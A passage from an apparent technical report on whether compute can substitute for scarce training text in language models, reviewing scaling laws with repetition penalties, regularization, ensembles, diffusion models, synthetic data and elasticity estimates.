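The limit depends heavily on R_N*, the constant for excess parameters. If extra parameters never lost value and the rest of the law stayed the same, the largest possible cut would be 117-fold. There is also reason to doubt the value of 5.3 for R_N*. Taken literally, it means that a developer making a single pass over half the text would need 2.1 times the compute, and that no amount of compute could offset a cut of more than 2.2-fold without repetition, whereas the Chinchilla law allows much larger cuts.

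Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a likely cause. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic constants of their law (A, B, E and the exponents) from Hoffmann's C4 runs instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-pass runs. Refitting the constants to those runs raised the figure to 99% and the estimate of R_N* from 5.3 to 3,294, which is effectively infinite. The saturation of parameters had mostly been compensating for the error in the constants.

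That result alone would suggest a limit far above tenfold. But Lovelace and colleagues also found that effective data is the wrong form for heavy repetition, because it leaves out overfitting. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, another filtered web collection, for up to 16 epochs. After fitting the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs, they used it to predict the repeated runs as if every token were fresh. The actual losses were higher, and the gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their law adds this gap as a separate penalty:

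L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here δ is a new exponent, unrelated to the δ in the effective-data formula. Repeated tokens count fully in the data term, but they also add to the penalty. With the standard training recipe, the fitted δ is 1.68, κ is 1.35 and γ is 0.64. The law explains 99% of the variation among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. When refitted to Muennighoff's runs, which were not used to develop it, the new law explains 96% of the variation among repeated runs, compared with 87% for the older form.

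The next table applies the same isoquant calculation to these laws, and the arithmetic is again the report's own. Because of the penalty, the result depends on the size of the starting dataset. The calculation starts from 1.6 billion tokens for the FineWeb fit and 84 billion for the fit to Muennighoff's runs, which keeps most of the results within the range of the experiments.

| Law | Compute for half the data | A quarter | An eighth | Largest possible cut |
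|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1.25 | 4.2 | no amount is enough | 7.1-fold |
| Effective data, published constants | 1.07 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 9.8-fold |
| Effective data, parameters never saturate | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.2 | 117-fold |
| Overfitting penalty, FineWeb runs | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 8.8-fold |
| Overfitting penalty, Muennighoff's runs | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 12-fold |

With the overfitting penalty, the limit is close to the original tenfold, although the original reason for it was probably wrong. The compute requirement rises differently as the text shrinks toward that limit. On the FineWeb fit, a developer can lose three quarters of its text and need only 3% more compute, but going from an eighth of the text to a ninth makes the target unreachable. The isoquant is nearly flat for most of its length and then turns sharply upward. This resembles fixed proportions, except that the corner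 is at about a ninth of the text the Chinchilla ratio calls for.

#### More epochs or a bigger model?

The two teams disagree about how to use extra compute on a fixed dataset. Under the original law, most of it should go into more epochs, because added parameters lose value faster than added epochs. The penalty law implies that a developer with enough compute should instead train a bigger model for fewer epochs, because the penalty rises steeply with repetition.

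Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the configuration that each law predicts to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the penalty law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and the effective-data law predicts 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The penalty law's configuration also had the lowest perplexity in the other two comparisons.

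An earlier test at a larger scale gave the opposite result. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models on the same 25 billion unique tokens, using 9.3 × 10^21 operations for each. The model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, slightly better than the 2.376 of the model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for 7.1 epochs. This is a single pair of runs with a small difference, but it used nearly 500 times the compute of the 2026 comparison. The best division of compute between parameters and epochs may well depend on scale or on the training recipe. The disagreement matters less for σ, because the isoquant is fairly flat around the best division and, under both laws, moderate data shortages take little extra compute to offset.

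#### The training recipe and the scale

The limit also depends on training settings such as weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and makes it harder for a model to memorize its data. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times the usual strength and found that the overfitting coefficient in a simpler version of their law fell by about 70%. The stronger setting made single-pass training worse at every compute budget, so it helps only when a developer repeats the data many times. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting was predicted to break even with the usual one at 3.2 × 10^18 operations. At about three times that budget, it reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the usual setting.

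In the isoquant calculation, a developer who starts from 1.6 billion tokens and switches to strong weight decay needs about 1.6 times the original compute to use an eighth of the text. This is more compute than the usual weight decay requires, but strong weight decay raises the largest possible cut in data from 8.8-fold to about 11-fold.

Much less is known about repetition in the datasets that leading developers use, which are thousands of times larger. In the FineWeb fit with standard weight decay, the penalty for a given number of repeats grows roughly with the square root of the dataset's size, if the ratio of parameters to unique tokens stays fixed. With a dataset 100 times as large, the penalty for the same number of repeats would be about ten times as large, while the reducible loss would be smaller. If that held at trillions of tokens, even halving the text could noticeably hurt performance.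 With strong weight decay, however, the fitted penalty hardly changes with scale. Lovelace and colleagues caution that their exponents may not hold for frontier models, and Muennighoff and colleagues point to a later project that successfully repeated data in the trillion-token range.

### Early stopping and the price of data

Developers normally watch the loss on held-out text and can keep the best version of a model instead of the last one. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built a law around that practice. It predicts the lowest loss that a run reaches at any point:

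L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

In their notation, D is the number of unique examples and T is the number processed, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and guesses evenly among all tokens. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The loss rises from E toward L₀ as h grows, whereas the loss in the Chinchilla law grows without limit as data shrinks to zero.

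Bryant and Liu trained models on handwritten digits, photographs, simulations of fluid flow and short stories, and also refitted their law to five published sets of language-model runs, including Muennighoff's. They tested their law against competing ones by fitting each to the runs that used less compute or smaller datasets and predicting the rest. Their law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, and in those 16 the best competing law's error was typically 1.5 times as large. One of the two exceptions was the test on the highest-compute runs with short stories, the only language data in their own experiments.

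The overfitting term affects σ, but the outer part of the formula doesn't, because it only relabels the isoquants. Since the overfitting term doesn't depend on training time, unlimited epochs can remove only the b/T^β part, leaving only model size to choose. A bigger model reduces the first term and increases the last, so each dataset has a best model size and a lowest achievable h. In the experiments with 60,000 handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

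Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero shows that this lowest h is proportional to D^(−αδ/(α + γ)). For any positive exponents, compute can therefore replace only a limited amount of data, but the limit is so sensitive to the exponents that the small errors common in fitting scaling laws produce large errors in it. Suppose unlimited compute could halve h with the original dataset. The largest possible cut in data would be about 7-fold if the combined exponent were 0.35, and 32-fold if it were 0.2. These two exponents are illustrative rather than fitted.

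Bryant and Liu also used the law to divide a budget between buying data and buying compute. When data is free, the best division is the Chinchilla one. As data gets more expensive, the best division shifts toward smaller datasets and more epochs. If compute and data had to be used in fixed proportions, the price of data would not affect this choice. For a developer minimizing the cost of reaching a given loss, σ is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to data when their relative price changes by 1%. The shift is a prediction from fitted laws rather than an observation of how developers respond to prices.

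### When only part of the text is scarce

In all these experiments, the whole dataset was scarce. More often, a developer has plenty of general web text but little of a particular kind, such as mathematics or a less common language. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, with 101 million to 805 million parameters, on mixtures of scarce target text and abundant general text. In the main experiments, the target text was German, limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the rest was English.

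In these mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, several times the four epochs that developers often treat as a ceiling. Bigger models overfitted sooner, but they still reached a lower loss on German before that happened. The best number of passes also rose with the total amount of training. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance to the constant supply of fresh English, which makes it harder for the model to memorize the German. They describe the mixture with a new version of effective data:

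D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

Here h is the share of training tokens taken from the scarce target text, and D_T is the effective amount of that text, which levels off with repetition as in Muennighoff's formula. In this expression, general tokens are perfect substitutes for effective target tokens, at a rate set by the constant τ, the value of a target token relative to a general one. The general term keeps increasing as compute grows, so effective data has no ceiling.

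Compute can therefore make up for more missing data when only one kind of text is short. Part of that gain comes from a third input, the general text, which also has to grow as training gets longer. The result doesn't carry over to a shortage of all text, which is the kind that forecasts of the total stock address. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a related substitution, replacing up to half of an 84-billion-token English dataset with computer code. The average score on their 19 language tasks did not fall, so the code made up for the missing English without extra compute.

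The amount of text worth training on can depend on compute. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and compared narrower and broader selections of the best ones. After 30 billion training tokens, models that used roughly the top 10% as their target text had a loss of 2.33, while those limited to the top 1% had a loss of 2.80 because they had repeated it so often. The top 5% was best for short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens. A developer with more compute should therefore accept lower-quality documents, which gives it more unique data than a fixed quality threshold would.

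## What else can compute extract from or add to a fixed dataset?

When text runs short, a developer with spare compute can repeat the text, change how the model trains on it, train several models and combine them, or have a model write new text. In experiments on small datasets, the best method for getting more from the same text has about the same effect as having five times as much text. Such methods let compute replace more data, but only up to a limit. Generated text could remove that limit only where something outside the dataset can check the text, such as a program that verifies proofs.

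### Moving the limit or removing it

Suppose a new training method makes each unique token worth g tokens under the old method, so that the loss f(C, U) becomes f(C, gU). Every isoquant then shifts toward less data by a factor of g but keeps its shape, so the values of σ along it don't change. If compute could previously offset at most a tenfold cut in data, a method with g = 5 raises that limit to fiftyfold, and extra compute still cannot offset a larger cut.

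A gain of this kind delays a shortage of text by a fixed amount of time. On the Chinchilla path, if compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%, the ratio of text needed to text available grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. A fivefold gain in data efficiency would offset that growth for about two and a half years, and a 1.3-fold gain for about five months.

The limit disappears only if σ stays at 1 or above however scarce data becomes relative to compute. Raising σ from 0.6 to 0.9 would loosen the limit without removing it. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by holding the unique text fixed and adding compute. The loss levels off above E, the loss of an ideal predictor, if a method has only loosened the limit, and keeps falling toward E if the method has removed it. A method can also raise σ along part of the isoquant without removing the limit, by making extra compute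 useful where it used to be useless.

### Stronger regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, starting with a model of 300 million parameters, about 30 times the compute-optimal size for a single pass over that much text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the best loss they reached by tuning model size and the number of epochs was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for four model sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Such measures against overfitting are called regularization. With the stronger setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, closely following

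L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters.

Combining several models worked better than training one bigger model. An ensemble averages the predictions of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. With models of 300 million parameters, the loss approached a limit of 3.34, and the excess above that limit shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of models. An ensemble of three already did better than the predicted limit for a single model of infinite size. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory that several features of a text may each be enough to predict what comes next. A single model tends to learn only one of these features, while separately trained models learn different ones. The best ensembles used somewhat overfitted members, trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than is best for a single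 model. This lowered the limit to 3.27.

#### How they extrapolated the limit

The headline figure of 5.17 times as much data comes from a series of fitted curves. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five members and estimated the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. They then fitted a curve through these four estimates to predict the loss if the members were also infinitely large, which was 3.17. They also measured the best loss of the ordinary recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and found it would reach 3.17 with about 1.03 billion.

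The first two steps extrapolate, while the last interpolates between measurements. An error of 0.1 in the estimated limit would change the gain from about 5 to about 3.7. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much data, so most of the gain doesn't depend on extrapolation.

With the text fixed, the loss levels off at 3.43 for single models and 3.17 for ensembles, so ensembling lowers the limit but does not remove it. The same team estimates a limit between 1.89 and 1.96 for unlimited text, and the curves fitted to the fixed-text results could have leveled off near 1.9 if the measurements had supported that. The ordinary recipe, the regularized one and the ensembles also improve at nearly the same rate as text is added, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, which is the pattern a constant multiplier on data would produce.

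If this gain multiplies the roughly tenfold limit from the repetition experiments, a developer could use compute to offset about a fiftyfold cut in data. But training five models of 1.4 billion parameters for about 16 epochs each takes roughly 11,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues were looking for the lowest loss, so it may be possible to reach the same loss with less compute.

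They also tested the methods on Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which had already been trained on a large general dataset. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the standard settings averaged 39.2%. Much of the data saving came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which raised the average score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Because the model had already been trained on so much other text, this result applies to a shortage of data in one field.

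### Training on partly hidden text

Other kinds of regularization can still provide some benefit on top of strong weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the usual objective and also had it predict the next token in a copy of the text with a random share of the tokens, up to half, hidden. This method takes two forward passes per batch instead of one, so it uses extra compute to improve data efficiency.

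The team trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, hiding text lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that, in the limit of infinite model size, the method is equivalent to having 1.06 times as much data at 100 million tokens and about 1.3 times as much at 200 to 400 million. The estimate depends on the formula used to compare the two recipes, and four formulas give values from 1.06 to 1.55 at 200 and 300 million tokens.

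A simple mathematical model explains how a language model can learn more from the same text. Each passage contains details that identify it, such as a rare name, and patterns that also occur elsewhere. A large enough model can reproduce its training text by recognizing the identifying details, in which case training does little to teach it the general patterns. If those details are sometimes hidden, the model has to use the patterns instead. Xu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, hiding text improves predictions on new text, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity.

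#### What their scaling law implies for σ

Their experiments also give a fairly direct estimate of substitution between parameters and unique data. Losing some text raised the loss more for bigger models, which the Chinchilla law's separate terms can't describe. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a different law:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The scaling law was fitted to runs on up to 300 million tokens and predicted the runs on 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

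The outer exponent only relabels the isoquants, so ρ determines most of the shape. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the limit on substitution vanishes. The experiments gave a ρ of 0.80. Applying the earlier formula for σ to the exponents inside the brackets gives an elasticity between parameters and unique data of 0.56 to 0.59, with the number of epochs chosen separately for each run. On Kim's regularized runs, ρ is 1.45 and the elasticity is between 0.41 and 0.52. The Chinchilla form, which predicts less accurately, would give 0.66 to 0.77 for Xu's runs. Better predictions also went together with harder substitution in Videau and colleagues' law for fresh text.

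The fitted law gives a loss of about 3.34 both for a 72-million-parameter model with 400 million unique tokens and for a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 100 million. A model 20 times as large can therefore make up for losing three quarters of the text. But even an infinitely large model would need about 90 million tokens to reach that loss, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model is close to the limit. The better regularization didn't remove this limit, but the law doesn't cover ensembles or generated text.

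### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides, and it generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. Because different tokens are hidden on each pass through the data, the model gets many different prediction tasks from the same passage. As a result, diffusion models learn more slowly at first but also take longer to overfit.

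*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. After a compute-optimal single pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65 and the autoregressive model 7.07. With repeated data, the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving.

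They also fitted the effective-data formula to both kinds of model. The constant that governs how quickly repeats lose value was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. The constant compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model, and a diffusion model gets less out of fresh text, so the result doesn't mean that diffusion raises the limit on substitution 16-fold. The formula also assumes a ceiling on effective data, so fitting it can't show whether one exists.

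Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with more text in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, which suggests a threefold gain in data efficiency. In a larger test, a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook its autoregressive counterpart on coding benchmarks after training on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs.

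#### Was the comparison fair?

Later work attributes most of this advantage to weak regularization of the autoregressive models. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models based on a 0.6-billion-parameter design for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. They tried diffusion and several changes to autoregressive training, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

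| Training method | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with tokens hidden as in diffusion | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens gave the autoregressive model almost all of the benefit of diffusion, and two standard kinds of regularization did better than either. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens and applying dropout to the attention layers in their autoregressive models, and neither helped. Gao and colleagues also got little benefit from attention dropout, which suggests that the earlier test missed the more effective settings.

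Xu and colleagues compared diffusion and autoregressive models using strong weight decay for both. At 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, they first reproduced the earlier result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the autoregressive model. Strong weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. The autoregressive model needed only 16 epochs, while the diffusion recipe allowed up to 500.

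Even that small difference may come from how researchers score diffusion models. They usually report an upper bound on the loss, since a diffusion model can reveal tokens in many orders. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, calculated the exact loss for the order the model actually uses. Their fitted curves imply that the upper bound is about 0.05 too high at 10^20 operations, close to the difference of 0.06 in Xu's comparison. When both are strongly regularized, neither kind of model has shown a clear advantage in data efficiency.

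Wang and colleagues also found that diffusion needs less extra compute than earlier work suggested. Under the older method of comparison, diffusion needed 17.8 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, and exact scoring reduced this to 12.8 times. Newer designs that reveal text in short blocks, with separate parts of the network for finished and hidden text, needed between 3.0 and 7.8 times as much, depending on block length. These comparisons don't test scarce data, but the lower compute requirement reduces one disadvantage of using diffusion when text runs short.

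The diffusion experiments also raise a problem for estimates of σ based on loss. Ni and colleagues found that benchmark scores could keep improving after the loss on new text had started to rise. One cause is overconfidence. A model that assigns extremely low probabilities to some correct tokens has a high loss even if it usually ranks the right answer first. In such cases, the elasticity for benchmark performance may differ from the elasticity for loss.

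### Would these gains hold for much larger datasets?

The table lists each measured or estimated gain and how long it would delay a shortage, at the growth rates used above, if it applied to the largest models.

| Method | Compared with | Unique tokens tested | Gain in data efficiency | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, infinite model size | Ordinary recipe | 200 million | 2.3 | 1.2 years |
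| Strong weight decay and ensembles, infinite size and number | Ordinary recipe | 200 million | 5.2 | 2.5 years |
| Partly hidden text, infinite model size | Strong weight decay | 200–400 million | about 1.3 | 5 months |
| Diffusion | Ordinary autoregressive recipe | 0.5–1.5 billion | about 3 | 1.7 years |
| Diffusion | Strong weight decay | 100 million | about 1 | none |

These gains don't simply multiply, since weight decay, hidden text and diffusion all work partly by preventing the same overfitting. The main evidence that they extend to larger datasets comes from Kim and colleagues, who repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that regularized ensembles gave gains of more than fivefold at every size. Their largest dataset was still thousands of times smaller than those leading developers use.

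A stronger reason for caution is that the gains appear when the model is very large for its dataset. Kim's biggest models had 7 parameters per unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, a model trained on 15 trillion unique tokens would have about 100 trillion parameters. If developers started at the compute-optimal level and quadrupled their compute every year while their text stayed the same, they would need almost seven years to reach the 11,000-fold increase that Kim's best ensemble used. Closer to the Chinchilla ratio, overfitting is a smaller problem, so preventing it helps less. In Xu's experiments, the best weight decay for the largest model fell from 3.2 to 0.8 as the text increased from 100 million to 400 million tokens.

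Diffusion needs more compute to overtake an ordinary autoregressive model as datasets grow. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that this threshold grows as U^2.17, where U is the dataset size, slightly faster than the compute for a Chinchilla-optimal single pass, which grows as U². The threshold is about 16,000 times the compute of that single pass with 100 million tokens, and would be over 100,000 times if extrapolated to 10 trillion. The extrapolation goes far beyond the range of the experiments, and newer diffusion designs might lower the threshold, but it suggests that diffusion's success on small datasets doesn't mean it will soon be useful for the largest models.

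### Turning compute into new text

A developer can also use compute to write more training text. A model can rephrase existing documents, changing their style or order while keeping their content. It can also write something new from them, such as exercises based on a textbook chapter or an article that connects two related documents. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* does this by training a model on pairs of related documents, so that it can write a new document to go with an existing one. A third option is to generate many solutions to a problem and keep only those that pass an outside check, such as running a program to see if it works.

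Generating text usually takes less compute than training on it. Generation takes about a third as many operations per token, so if the same size of model does both, it adds about a third to the compute for a single training pass. Generation can take much more compute when outside checks reject most attempts. If 1 in 100 attempts passes, generating the accepted text takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it once, and the multiple grows as the problems get harder.

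#### A test without outside data

Many experiments with synthetic text don't hold the dataset fixed, because the model that generates the text was trained on far more data than the model that learns from it. The second model benefits indirectly from that extra data, so these experiments overstate how well compute can replace text. A developer that has already used all the available text can't get this benefit, because there is no model trained on more.

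Kim and colleagues avoided this problem. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it write text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the real text. According to their data-scaling curves, training on roughly 1.5 times as much real text would give the same improvement. The real text in the mixture was important, since earlier research found that models trained on other models' output can get progressively worse.

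When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, a single model trained on the mixture reached a loss of 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run. Transferring what one model has learned to another in this way is called distillation. It makes ensembles more practical because the developer needs the extra models only during training.

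Kim and colleagues think the new model benefits because it combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much like a small ensemble. If so, this gain overlaps with the gain from ensembles, and the two shouldn't be multiplied. A single model trained on text from the eight-model ensemble did no better than the ensemble itself, which is consistent with this.

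#### Does more synthetic text keep helping?

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) measured how the accuracy of models of several sizes on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, changes with the amount of synthetic text used in training. Accuracy rose predictably, but the improvements began to diminish after about 300 billion tokens. In the paper's extrapolation, a model with 8 billion parameters approaches its ceiling at about 1 trillion synthetic tokens, and one with 3 billion parameters at about 4 trillion.

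Hundreds of billions of useful tokens would be a large addition to the supply of mathematical text. But each model size has a ceiling, so generating more text with the same method eventually stops helping, just as repeating data does. The curves don't show whether a better generator or harder problems would raise the ceiling, and a result for mathematics is weak evidence about fields where correct answers are harder to recognize.

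For general web text, Xu and colleagues cite *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a follow-up by several members of Kim's team, which found that loss on real web text fell as the number of rephrased versions of each document grew. This shows that compute can replace some data through rephrasing. Testing whether the limit has moved or disappeared would take a longer series of such runs, with the original documents fixed and the rephrasing model trained only on them.

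Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect synthetic text to replace real text only in part, because it is a poor substitute for real examples of unusual cases and new fields. Substitution might be easy (high σ) for common patterns that the dataset already covers well and nearly impossible (σ near zero) for facts that it doesn't contain.

### Can processing a dataset add information?

The main theoretical objection to synthetic text is that it can't contain more information about the world than its sources. Let W be the facts a developer wants its model to learn, T the original text and S the text generated from it. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that the original and generated text together carry about the world is

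I(W; T, S) = I(W; T) + I(W; S | T)

The last term is the information S adds about W once T is known. It is zero because, given T, S depends only on the generating procedure and random numbers, neither of which has any further connection to W. So I(W; S) can't exceed I(W; T). This is the data processing inequality, and it also applies to rephrasing, ensembles and any other use of compute on a closed dataset.

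Even with infinite compute, an ideal learner trained on a given text can't reduce its loss to E if the text leaves anything relevant uncertain. For a closed dataset, σ therefore can't stay at 1 or above at every level of scarcity.

But the inequality doesn't show where the limit is, and real learners may be far from it. Under it, everything that follows from the text counts as already known, however much compute it would take to work out. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, yet a player who has only read them plays badly. Working through example games adds no information in this sense but makes the player much better. Likewise, Kim and colleagues lowered the loss from 3.75 to an estimated 3.17 without adding any text, so the ordinary recipe had left a lot of the available information unused. Generated text can help in the same way, by spelling out connections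 that a model would otherwise miss.

If this reply is right, σ could be fairly high between the current recipes and the ideal learner's limit, and researchers could keep finding methods that extend the practical limit. Nobody knows how far they could extend it, because the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens is unknown.

#### What outside checks add

An outside check breaks the assumption behind the inequality, because the accepted text then depends on something other than the original dataset. The check adds little information in bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the solution, and only about 0.08 bits if 1% of attempts pass. A token of human text that a model predicts with a loss of 3.17 carries about 4.6 bits, although many of those concern wording rather than facts. One bit about whether a long proof is correct may still be more useful than many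 bits about wording.

The effect on σ depends on what does the checking. A proof checker follows rules that fit in a short program, so it adds very little information about the world. But it lets a developer turn compute into correct proofs that no real learner would have found by reading the original text alone. In mathematics, and in programming tasks with reliable tests, the supply of verified examples can grow with compute. Unique data is then no longer a fixed input, and σ between compute and human text could be 1 or higher if models keep finding solvable problems that teach them something new and the compute needed to find each one rises slowly enough.

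Checking answers about biology, business or people's preferences requires an experiment or a human judgment. These checks add new facts, so they could move the limit indefinitely, but each one takes laboratory equipment or someone's time as well as compute. The supply of this data depends partly on economic activity, so counting it as compute substituting for data would overstate σ. If a general-purpose model needs knowledge from these fields as well as from mathematics and programming, it would still be short of data even with unlimited verified proofs.

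## Has the elasticity been measured?

Nobody has yet measured σ between compute and unique data at the scale of leading models. Estimates derived from scaling laws come from much smaller runs and depend heavily on the formula researchers chose to fit. Researchers could get better estimates by training models on many combinations of compute and data and finding the combinations that reach the same loss, which traces an isoquant directly. Economists could also study how firms change their mix of compute and data when relative prices change. The experiment keeps the training method fixed. Firms' purchase records cover real budgets, but they also reflect everything else that changed at the time.

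### Controlled runs in computer vision

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper led by researchers at MIT, takes the experimental route. The team started with an image-recognition model that already knew 500 classes of objects, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) on classes it had not seen. They used 80 settings, with 2 to 500 classes, 13 to 1,300 images per class and models of 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. They then fitted this law to 4,000 observations:

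L = e^k × (A/U^a + B/T^b + S/N^c + G)

U is the number of images, T is the number of training steps, and N is the number of parameters. Images and steps are separate inputs here, so U measures unique data.

The paper's appendix gives a formula for σ with two errors. It is the reciprocal of the standard definition, and it raises each input to a positive power where the loss law has a negative one. As written, the formula always gives values above 1. All the values in the paper's results are below 1, so the team evidently inverted the formula before using it, but the wrong signs seem to have remained. These signs make the steps term much larger than the data term, and the published values for images and steps are almost exactly 1/(1 + a). The table compares the published values with values recalculated from the paper's fitted constants, using the same formula as for parameters and tokens in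 the Chinchilla law. All values are for 100,000 images, 1 million steps and 5 million parameters.

| Classes | Images and steps: published | Recalculated | Images and model size: published | Recalculated | Steps and model size: published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
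| 500 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The paper concludes that data is almost as replaceable as in a Cobb-Douglas function when tasks are simple, and becomes a stronger complement as tasks get harder. After the correction, this pattern is weaker for images and steps, and nearly disappears for images and model size.

The paper also wrongly interprets a σ near 1 as meaning that 1% more images can make up for 1% fewer steps. σ doesn't determine that rate of exchange. By the paper's estimates for the two-class task, 1% more steps improves performance by 0.021% and 1% more images improves it by 0.009%, so making up for 1% fewer steps would take about 2.3% more images.

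The results for simple tasks are also extrapolations. The team calculated σ at 100,000 images, but the largest two-class dataset had only 2,600. The fitted data exponent for the two-class task is only 0.02, so ten times as many images would shrink the data term by about 4%. For the tasks with 100 and 500 classes, 100,000 images is within the tested range.

The fitted law also gives a range for the elasticity between compute and unique data. Training compute is proportional to steps times parameters. If a developer splits compute optimally between steps and parameters, their two terms combine into one with exponent bc/(b + c), which is about 0.21 for the 500-class task. The elasticity between compute and images must then lie between 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + 0.21), or between 0.69 and 0.83. For 100 classes, the range is 0.76 to 0.82.

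These numbers are less of a measurement than they appear. The paper acknowledges that a loss law whose terms add gives a σ below 1 whatever the results of the runs. The law also has no overfitting term, so it predicts that extra steps on a handful of images never raise the loss. Its estimated floor, G, is negative, which is impossible for a real loss. G doesn't enter σ directly, but a wrong value distorts the exponents, which do. The starting model had already been trained on a large photo collection, so the experiment only covers a shortage of data for one task.

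### What firms' purchases can show

The second method relies on an equation that follows from cost minimization with a CES function:

ln(C/U) = constant + σ × ln(price of data ÷ price of compute)

Estimating the elasticity requires the quantities each firm used, the prices it paid, and a price change unrelated to the firm's own needs. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, had all three for ordinary business computing. A large cloud provider gave them seven years of monthly records on tens of thousands of firms, including gigabytes stored, processor hours and prices. They estimated a σ between data and computation of 0.32 in manufacturing and 0.44 in software. Their model let each firm differ in how productively it used computation, so that they wouldn't mistake such differences for responses to prices.

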